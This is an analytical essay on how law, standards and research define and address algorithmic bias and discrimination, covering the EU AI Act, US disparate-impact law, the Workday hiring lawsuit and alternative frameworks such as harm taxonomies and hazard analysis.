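However, the Act does not define bias. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) points out that different disciplines use the word differently and would take different measures against it, so providers can't be sure what they have to do. If the hospital scale were a high-risk AI system, for example, its constant error would be a bias in the statistical sense but not in the sense of unequal treatment.

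The provider would have trouble using this ambiguity as an excuse. Article 10(3) separately requires data to be as free of errors as possible, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, whoever the errors affect. The missing definition of "bias" matters more when the data are correct, because a provider that takes the word to mean error may find nothing wrong with accurate records of an unequal society.

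Point (d) of the same paragraph, which covers the assumptions a provider makes about what its data "are supposed to measure and represent", may help here. Deman leaves it out because it imposes no direct duty concerning discrimination. But the health-care program that used cost as a stand-in for medical need failed because of a wrong assumption of this kind, and a provider who had written the assumption down might have questioned it.

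Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become part of its later training data. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against applicants from one demographic group. If its developers retrain it on its own results, the bias may grow. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

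The Act would probably not have prevented Robodebt. Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26, which hardly counts as inference.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 10 and 15 do not yet apply. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote by the member states' governments, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Omnibus lists late technical standards and unprepared national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

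The regulation also changed the rule on sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. This can make bias harder to find, because a manufacturer checking whether an oximeter works equally well for all ethnic groups needs to know each test patient's ethnic group. Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The amending regulation replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and the providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk.

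The data may be used only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must control access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deman objected to the same deletion rule in the old Article 10(5), because checking for bias is a continuous process and it is hard to say when a bias has been corrected. An organisation that deletes the data after one successful test would have to collect them again to repeat the test after the next update.

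Article 4a only gives permission. It explicitly creates no duty to look for bias for organisations other than providers of high-risk systems. Sex and age are not special categories of personal data, so a company doesn't need this article to compare rejection rates for men and women, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

### A draft standard for "unwanted" bias

European standards are supposed to supply the technical details. The one for bias is prEN 18283, a draft that covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing it. Once a standard is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers can't yet rely on prEN 18283 in this way.

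The draft covers bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 uses a similar qualifier, which is practical because no system that sorts people can treat them all alike. The provider and deployer also know best what the system is for.

But the people who suffer from a bias are usually neither the provider nor the deployer. An employer may be happy with a program that favours applicants who have never taken a career break, and the software company may be happy to sell it. If the standard went no further, a bias could escape scrutiny because it suits the provider and deployer. Article 10(2)(f) applies to any bias likely to have one of the listed effects, whether or not they want it. The final standard would be safer if it used that list as a minimum and let companies add to it. Following a standard under the AI Act would not be a defence against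 a claim of discrimination, which a court decides under other laws.

### Is the AI Act about bias and not discrimination?

In a Vienna law thesis published in August 2026, Deman argues that the Act is best understood as product-safety law. The EU based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, and the Act uses the usual tools of product regulation, such as risk management, testing and documentation. These work best on properties that engineers can measure. In Deman's view, bias is a concept from computer science and fits this approach, but discrimination does not because it is a legal and moral judgement about a result. A system can meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate. Deman concludes that the Act supports non-discrimination law by making discrimination less likely, while non-discrimination law determines whether it has occurred.

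The conclusion about the division of labour seems right to me, but the contrast between technical bias and normative discrimination is too sharp. To apply Article 10(2)(f), an engineer must judge which biases are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and can't settle that by measurement. Discrimination also doesn't have to start with a technical bias. Deman's opening example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected at least 35,000 parents. The tax authorities' software used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The software may also have had technical errors, but counting foreign nationality against people was objectionable whether or not it did.

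There is still a good case for the product-safety approach, because it applies before anyone is hurt, does not depend on a victim who can afford a lawyer, and can cover a fault that harms all patients equally. Its weakness is that compliance is largely procedural. Deman finds vague terms throughout, such as "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and notes that the duties apply to individual systems, so they do not cover bias that arises when several AI systems interact.

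### One hiring tool under two laws

Suppose an employer buys a program that scores CVs. A thousand men and a thousand equally qualified women apply, and the program rejects 60% of the men and 72% of the women. It receives no information about sex, but it deducts points for gaps in employment because the people whom managers promoted in the training data had few. This lowers women's scores more, because women more often interrupt their careers to care for children.

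The AI Act generally treats hiring software as high-risk, so before selling the program, the provider would have to examine the training data, notice that career gaps may disadvantage women, and take appropriate measures. It might remove the deduction or train the program on a better measure of performance than promotions. The Act does not specify how large a gap between the rejection rates is acceptable. If the provider ignores the problem, authorities can fine it or order it to act. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

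EU non-discrimination law starts from the applicant's disadvantage. The program doesn't use sex, so it probably doesn't discriminate directly by treating her less favourably than a man in a comparable situation. (If it deducted points specifically for maternity leave, it would, because EU law treats unfavourable treatment connected with maternity leave as sex discrimination.) The claim would be one of indirect discrimination, for which a court has to ask:

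1. Does a neutral criterion put women at a particular disadvantage compared with men?
2. Does the employer have a legitimate aim, such as finding people who will do the job well?
3. Is the criterion an appropriate and necessary means to that aim?

The first step requires a suitable comparison, which is easy here because the men and women are equally qualified. If the men had been more experienced, the employer could argue that a comparison of all applicants was misleading. At the third step, the employer would need evidence that gaps predict poor performance. If gaps predict only that managers will pass someone over for promotion, the deduction is not an appropriate way to find good workers. Even if gaps do predict performance, the deduction is unnecessary if a short work test would predict performance just as well and reject fewer women.

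The outcome can differ under the two laws. The employer may lose in court because a work test was available, even if the provider examined its data carefully and documented everything. A provider who never examined its data breaks the AI Act even if the program rejects men and women equally often. The miscalibrated scale may not support a claim under non-discrimination law, but the AI Act's accuracy rules would apply.

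Non-discrimination law already applies, regardless of how the disadvantage arose, but proving a case is difficult. The applicant must establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination before the employer has to disprove it or justify the criterion. Deman lists three obstacles: nobody may be able to explain how the model reached its decision, companies treat the technical evidence as confidential, and applicants rarely have the money or expertise to analyse it. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have eased some of these problems, but announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw it.

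Older case law makes the first obstacle less serious than it looks. In the Danfoss case of 1989, employees of a Danish company could not tell how their wages were set, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The EU's Court of Justice held that in such a case the employer must prove that its pay system does not discriminate. A company that can't explain its model may therefore be worse off in court than one that can. The Danish union had the pay figures, however, while a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how many other women the program rejected. In the Meister case of 2012, the court held that applicants have no right to information about whom the employer hired, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer.

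Public equality bodies may be better placed, because the amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets them request documents about a system from the authority that supervises it if they need the documents for their work.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law makes a similar distinction under other names. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting applicants because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute.

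*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps of a disparate-impact case. The applicant identifies a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs without such an effect.

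In the example, the program lets through 40% of the men and 28% of the women, so women's selection rate is 70% of men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a figure below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the numbers. To test it, write $p_m$ and $p_w$ for the two selection rates, $p$ for the overall rate and $n$ for the number of applicants of each sex. The gap measured in standard errors is

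$$z=\frac{p_m-p_w}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

With 1,000 applicants of each sex, this is $0.12/0.0212 \approx 5.7$, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 of each, the same rates give $0.12/0.0947 \approx 1.3$, which could easily be due to chance. A small employer's program may therefore be as unfair as a large one's but much harder to challenge.

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. In it, he argued that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will consider race and try to balance their workforce, although the law is supposed to make them treat people as individuals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination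 law, to stop using the theory. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The order does not change the statute, so applicants can still sue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI. For AI, the loss of federal enforcement has therefore so far been mostly a loss of cases the agency might have brought. But the EEOC had supported one private case, and individuals rarely have its resources.

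The order's concern about quotas has some basis. An employer who only wants the two selection rates to match could add points to women's scores, which would itself be disparate treatment. But the third step of the test favours a better remedy, because it requires an alternative practice that serves the employer just as well. Without disparate-impact liability, applicants would have little protection from a program that never receives their sex or race, since it can disadvantage them without anyone intending to discriminate.

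Colorado tried to add duties like those in the EU. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision and letting them correct their data and ask for human review. This is easier for companies to follow, and it may help applicants find out that a program rejected them. But the new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, so an applicant who learns that she lost points for a career gap must still use other laws to challenge the deduction.

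### Mobley v. Workday

The EEOC supported a private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells human resources software, including tools that help employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied to more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's tools and received no offers (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

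In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. Workday had argued that it was not the applicants' employer. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court found that the complaint adequately alleged that Workday was an agent of the employers, which was enough under the federal statutes. A software company may therefore be liable for discrimination even if its customers make the final decisions.

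In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They then alleged that the tools use information such as employment gaps, which often go with illnesses like cancer. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let this claim and claims under California law proceed in June.

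Workday calls the claims false. It says that its technology considers only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Not considering protected traits is a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment, but it doesn't address the allegation about career gaps, which could serve as a proxy for illness. The test results would be relevant to that allegation if they were available.

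The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November. The company says the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer switches on and configures separately. It argues there is no evidence that these features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

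These are serious objections to treating all the applicants as one group. A feature might disadvantage older people at one employer and not at another. Workday also points out that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this similarity doesn't show whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on. Neither side can show that without data on age. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

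### "Unbiased AI" in federal contracts

US federal rules on buying AI use "bias" in another sense. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into answers unless the user asks for these or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings.

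In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies have to include the principles in contracts for language models. They also have to ask vendors for documentation, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Under the executive order, an agency that ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply can charge the vendor the cost of shutting the model down.

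There is a reasonable case for such rules. Civil servants who use a language model for research need accurate answers, and a government has good reason not to buy software whose answers covertly favor one party. The Viking pictures were also a real fault, since the generator systematically misrepresented the past. The main objection is that the government that sets the standard has its own political views. The order gives DEI as its example of ideological dogma and none from the other side, so vendors may avoid accurate answers that the administration dislikes. The order also doesn't provide a measure of neutrality, and as with pictures of nurses, people who disagree about the right standard will disagree about which answers are slanted.

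The rules are in tension with efforts to prevent discrimination. Another executive order from December 2025 criticised Colorado's original law on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This can happen. For example, a hospital could equalise the cancer test's results only by misdiagnosing people. But correcting a bad label can both reduce inequality and make a system better at its task, as it did when researchers trained the health-care program on illness instead of cost.

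If a vendor sold a federal agency a language model that screened CVs as the program in the example does, the higher rejection rate for women would not in itself violate either principle. A vendor who trained the model to ignore career gaps might even be accused of building in an ideological judgement. The vendor could reply that gaps don't predict how well someone will do the job, so ignoring them makes the model more accurate. If gaps do predict performance to some extent, the vendor would have to defend the change on grounds of fairness instead.

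## What other ways of describing the risk have been proposed?

Buyers, courts and standards bodies can mean different things when they ask for software without bias, and some researchers would rather describe the risk in other terms. Their proposals give quite different accounts of Robodebt, which produced false welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, and of the US health-care program that predicted costs correctly but failed to select sicker Black patients.

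### Lists of harms

One alternative is to describe the risk by how people are harmed. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from members of a group, for example by refusing them loans. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group or leaves it out, as when the Lensa app turned an Asian reporter's photographs into sexualised pictures.

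In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 publications and identified five categories of harm. They added quality-of-service harms (such as a voice assistant that doesn't understand some accents), interpersonal harms such as loss of privacy, and harms to society such as the spread of misinformation. An assessor can use the list to ask who might suffer each harm.

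Robodebt would appear under several headings, including economic loss and damage to people's well-being. The health-care program would appear as a lost opportunity for Black patients. A list like this covers discrimination well and includes many technical harms, but it counts statistical bias only if it hurts someone. Even then, the bias may not fit the expected heading. Shelby and colleagues define quality-of-service harms as a system working disproportionately badly for certain social groups. A hospital scale that reads 2 kg too heavy for everyone does not fit that definition, so an assessor would have to notice the overdoses it causes under health.

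The main weakness of such a list is that it records consequences without their causes or justification. Repaying a false debt and a real one both count as economic losses. Defenders can reply that assessors who start from known causes will overlook harms with unfamiliar causes. That is a good reason to use a list early in a project, but someone still has to decide which losses are objectionable.

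### Harms and wrongs

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, object that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines "harm". Some writers who do define it count only wrongful setbacks as harms. Diberardino and colleagues prefer to separate harms from wrongs, as Joel Feinberg did. For Feinberg, a harm leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, while a wrong is morally indefensible treatment.

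If a company has good reasons for layoffs and its program justifiably selects an employee, the employee is harmed but not wronged. If another company's program rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group, she is wronged even if she has a job offer she prefers and loses nothing. An assessor would therefore ask who is worse off, and separately whether anyone had a claim to be treated differently.

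In Robodebt, people who paid false debts were both harmed and wronged. Those who proved their earnings and paid nothing lost little more than time, but the government had still accused them without good grounds. A recipient who had under-reported their earnings and repaid exactly the right sum was worse off but had little reason to complain about the amount.

In the health-care case, Diberardino and colleagues think that, because the whole system was unjust, the program wronged white patients as well as Black ones, even though some white patients benefited. This is hard to accept. A white patient who received a sicker patient's place benefited from an injustice, but it is unclear what the white patient was owed and did not get.

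This approach covers discrimination and technical harm without treating either as a type of the other. Statistical bias is neither a harm nor a wrong in itself. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with Feinberg's definition of harm, which depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the program denies a patient extra care, but without the program a busy doctor would have denied it too. The patient is no worse off, so on this definition the program did no harm. Keeping wrongs separate from harms helps here, because the patient may still have been owed a fair assessment.

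Diberardino and colleagues also advise developers not to build a system if they can reasonably anticipate that it will wrong people. Developers who do build a system should still try to reduce the harms they can foresee. This is sensible, but team members who disagree about what is morally defensible will disagree about what to build. The paper recommends consulting the people affected, partly because the same design can harm some people more than others. An unexplained diagnosis, for instance, may not trouble most patients but could lead someone who has faced discrimination in health care to refuse treatment. Consultation can reveal such effects, though the people consulted may disagree too.

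### Does the system work?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people debating AI ethics too often assume that products do what their makers claim. Some products are designed for impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals by their faces. Others have engineering faults, fail once people start using them, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

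Amanda Coston and colleagues (2023) apply the social science concept of validity to software in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. A tool is valid if it measures or predicts what its users think it does. Before building one, a team would ask whether the recorded outcome is a good stand-in for what decision-makers want to know, and whether the data suit the people the tool will be used on.

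Assessors can see that Robodebt fails this test without comparing groups, because an annual average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The health-care program is valid for planning a budget but not for finding the patients who most need care. Its scores are the same in both uses, so a certificate that the program "works" would mean little unless it named the use. This approach is the best of the alternatives at detecting statistical bias, as long as assessors check the program against its target and not just its label. It also covers the technical harm that results.

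Describing the risk as a failure to work is less useful against systems that do exactly what their owners want. A facial recognition program that never made a mistake would be very useful to a government that wanted to arrest peaceful protesters. Advocates of this description can reply that working is only the first requirement, and that consumer protection and product liability law already deal with products that don't work. Coston and colleagues similarly distinguish a tool's validity from whether it serves the right values. But buyers may forget the distinction, since a tool that has passed a validity test is easier to sell for any purpose.

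### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers look for ways a system could hurt people before it does. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about applying two safety engineering methods to machine learning. The interviews suggested that the methods could give ethical assessments a useful structure but would be hard to use at the industry's fast pace.

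In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part could fail and gives each failure three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. They are severity $S$, frequency of occurrence $O$, and difficulty of detection $D$. The product determines which failures the team deals with first:

$$\text{priority}=S\times O\times D$$

Suppose a team rates both cases 8 for severity and 10 for occurrence. Robodebt's fault is easy to detect, because anyone can compare the average with a student's payslips, so it gets a 2 for detection and a priority of 160. The health-care program's fault is much harder to detect, because its forecasts match actual costs, so it gets a 9 and a priority of 720. This ranking makes sense for a team deciding where it needs better tests, but a fault that is easy to detect is no less dangerous if the people in charge ignore it. Robodebt continued for years after lawyers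 had warned that averaging might be unlawful.

The other method, system-theoretic process analysis, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram showing who controls what and what information each controller gets back. They look for actions that could be unsafe even if every component works as designed. In Robodebt, the agency controlled people's debts and relied on their replies to correct mistakes, so leaving the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters weakened an essential safeguard. In the health-care case, an analyst might notice that the makers learned whether patients had been expensive, but not whether sick patients had been passed over.

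European standards bodies are extending hazard analysis to people's rights. Their draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) is meant to help providers comply with the AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for March 2027.

The draft defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm includes damage to people's health and any interference with their fundamental rights, even if the interference leaves no one worse off. The draft gives the example of someone accessing another person's private information without consent, which on Feinberg's account could be a wrong without being a harm.

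Like the AI Act, the draft probably does not cover Robodebt, but an assessor can still apply its method. In Robodebt, the hazard is the averaging rule, and people with uneven incomes are exposed to it when the agency reviews their payments. The harms include interference with their rights and any illness the stress causes. In the health-care program, the hazard is the use of cost as a label, and the harms are untreated illness and discrimination.

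The draft also classifies people as vulnerable if their socio-economic circumstances make them depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood. This would cover welfare recipients whatever their sex or ethnic origin. Of the alternatives, hazard analysis in this form covers discrimination and technical harm most evenly, and statistical bias can enter the analysis as a hazard. (Confusingly, the draft uses "proxies" for organisations that represent affected people, such as charities, and not for correlated variables.)

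One objection is that rights are not quantities that a company can weigh against its other aims. *AI Risk Management* partly addresses this by distinguishing absolute rights, which no one may limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. It also states that a measure of severity need not be a number. But providers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the draft does not specify a maximum. It describes acceptable risk as depending on "the current values of society", which leaves much to the judgement of a company with a commercial interest in the result.

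### Power and social structure

Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang (2022) ask in the subtitle of *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* why people talk about bias when they mean power. They argue that talk of biased data reduces social problems to defects in a dataset and ignores the conditions in which people produce it. Data workers often sort pictures or texts into categories that a client has chosen, so looking for the workers' prejudices will not show why the client chose those categories. Miceli and colleagues propose documenting who commissioned a dataset, who did the work and under what conditions.

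In the health-care case, an assessor would ask who chose cost as the label and who gained from that choice. In Robodebt, the assessor would notice that the government held the records and wrote the rules but expected recipients to prove that they owed nothing. That imbalance explains better than a statistical account does how such a crude error could last for years. The approach covers discrimination and the mistreatment of poor people who share no protected characteristic, but it explains little about statistical bias.

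A government has the same power over welfare recipients whether the debt it reclaims is real or false, so someone has to do the arithmetic to find out which debts are false. Miceli and colleagues can accept this, since they call for cooperation between research on bias and research on power. In Robodebt, an investigator needs the arithmetic to establish the fault and an analysis of power to explain why officials could ignore it.

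Ferrara also looks beyond individual predictions to "structure", but in that thesis the word means any setting where relationships shape results, such as a transport network, a social network or a ranking. One of Ferrara's examples is route recommendations that ruin local shops by sending all pedestrians elsewhere. If two parallel streets are 500 and 510 metres long and an app always recommends the shorter one, a thousand people each save 10 metres, or about seven seconds, while the shops on the longer street lose all thousand as potential customers. This happens even though the app estimates every distance correctly and treats every user alike.

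An auditor could measure this loss without asking who had the authority to make the shortest route the app's aim. Measuring structure in Ferrara's sense therefore cannot replace the study of power, although it reveals some of power's effects. In the health-care program, places are limited and each patient's chance depends on the other patients' scores, so the method would show who displaces whom. It adds little in Robodebt, where the agency calculated each debt separately.

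### Naming the moral commitments

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that the term "bias" is too broad because it can refer to a statistical error, a stereotype or a political disagreement, which have different causes and need different remedies. Neuman would replace "the single axis of bias" with a map of a model's moral commitments, such as whose welfare it gives weight to, whether it protects liberty at the expense of total welfare, and whether it favors compensation for past injustice.

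Neuman suggests drawing such a map by asking language models about imaginary societies whose groups have unfamiliar names, such as Orins and Belans. Suppose there are 90 Orins and 10 Belans. One policy gives each Orin an income of 10 and each Belan an income of 1, and another gives them 8 and 6. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 people can expect an income of $0.9\times10+0.1\times1=9.1$ under the first policy and $0.9\times8+0.1\times6=7.8$ under the second. A model that maximises expected income will therefore choose the first policy, while one that gives priority to the worst-off, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended for a society's basic institutions, will choose the second.

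A researcher can then rename the groups "white" and "Black", or swap the names. If the answer changes although the numbers don't, the labels are affecting it. Neuman also wants to compare models before and after the training that makes them behave as their developers want. If a model's answers always refer to rights and inclusion, it might be applying a principle or repeating language that this training rewarded. Neuman warns against calling such a model unbiased, because that would treat one moral outlook as neutral.

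Such a map would have been useful for the health-care program. A hospital could defend using cost as the label if it openly aimed to save money, but not if it had promised to treat the sickest first. The map is hardly needed for Robodebt, because no serious theory of justice supports collecting debts that people do not owe.

Not every allegation of bias ultimately relies on a conception of justice, as Neuman claims it does. A technician who says that the hospital scale is biased by 2 kg needs only a known weight. Neuman's approach therefore suits disputes about discrimination but contributes little to finding statistical bias or technical faults. Someone also has to decide which commitments belong on the map and how to weigh them, and Neuman concedes that there is no neutral way to do this. The reply is that people can at least argue about written commitments, whereas a single bias score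 hides them.

### NIST's three kinds of bias

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the word "bias" but divided it into three categories in a 2022 report, Special Publication 1270. Systemic bias arises when an institution's ordinary rules and practices favour some groups, even if nobody there is prejudiced. Statistical and computational bias includes errors from unrepresentative samples. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, such as trusting a computer too readily. NIST compares the three to an iceberg, with technical biases as the visible part.

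The health-care program involves all three. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the label misstated their needs, and the people who chose the label apparently didn't see the problem. This supports NIST's advice to look beyond the data. Robodebt fits less well because, although its averaging rule was a computational error, two officials also misled others about the scheme, and deliberate misconduct is not an error in thinking.

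In its 2024 profile on generative AI, NIST listed "harmful bias or homogenization" as one of twelve risks. Homogenisation means that a model's outputs become too similar. If 1,000 applicants ask the same chatbot for a cover letter and get nearly identical letters, no applicant is treated worse than another, but employers learn less about each of them. Bias and homogenisation can have a common cause, because a model that favours the most common pattern in its data may both misrepresent minorities and produce similar outputs for everyone. They still need separate tests, since comparing groups will not show that everyone received the same letter. Homogenisation is also a concern when many employers use the same model and reject the same people.

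Political support for this work has weakened. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the generative AI profile accompanies. The plan did not call for the framework to be withdrawn, and it did not mention Special Publication 1270. Much of NIST's account could survive such a revision, because unrepresentative samples, excessive trust in computers and homogenisation are problems whatever one thinks of diversity policies. The category most at risk is systemic bias, and it would be hard to explain what went wrong in the health-care program without it.

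### How the choice of terms affects what institutions study

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

There is a case for specialising, since Britain already has an equality regulator and a data protection regulator, and the National Physical Laboratory found the unequal error rates in police facial recognition. However, a body that excludes "bias" without defining it may exclude more than it intended. A future failure like Robodebt would be neither a cyberattack nor, on most definitions, discrimination, so it could easily fall outside everyone's remit. An institute set up to check whether public systems work would have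 an obvious reason to examine it.

In the United States, the word "bias" came to refer to research on political slant. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. The instructions no longer listed AI fairness among the skills expected of researchers, and they gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". A researcher studying bias under these instructions would test whether a model's answers lean to one political side instead of whether it treats women's applications worse.

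The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has also changed how it presents bias. The January 2025 edition had a section on bias under malfunctions, next to reliability and loss of control. That category fits cases like the inaccurate oximeters better than it fits a program that works as its makers intended and still discriminates. The 2026 edition kept the sections on reliability and loss of control but dropped the separate section on bias. This doesn't show that the problem is considered solved, but readers who use the table of contents as a list of risks won't find bias there.

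### How experts rank discrimination

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study treats "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", "unequal performance across groups" and "lack of capability or robustness" as three separate risks. The first and third are close to the distinction between discrimination and technical faults, and the second falls between them.

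Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and false information. The fifth scored an average of 3.44 out of 5 for severity, so discrimination scored no higher. Discrimination was also not among the five most common answers when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most. The fifth most common answer was chosen by 21.6% of the experts. Still, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, reports that experts rated health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, with a median of 4 out of 5.

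These figures depend heavily on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues gave the experts descriptions of each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Severity | Physical harm | Financial loss (US dollars) | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under \$10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | \$10,000 to \$1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
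| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | \$1 million to \$100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | \$100 million to \$10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | \$100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

On this scale, Robodebt's financial harm alone was severe, since the refunds came to roughly half a billion US dollars. The health-care program would be minor or substantial as a case of differential treatment, even though such software is widely used. It would rank higher if an expert counted deaths among the patients who missed out on care. So when experts compare discrimination with other risks, their ratings partly depend on which kind of harm they have in mind. The study acknowledges that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

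The severity ratings for different risks also came from different people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 100 claimed expertise in discrimination and 120 in dangerous capabilities. If specialists tend to worry more about their own subject, a small difference between two average ratings may reflect who answered. The question about top concerns avoids this problem, because all the experts could choose from the full list of risks.

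One participant asked what an AI system's harm should be compared with, using a formula that estimates kidney function as an example. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover. If they would otherwise go untested, an expert who compares the formula with no testing may find that it does little harm, while one who compares it with an accurate test for everyone will count the deaths as harm from the formula.
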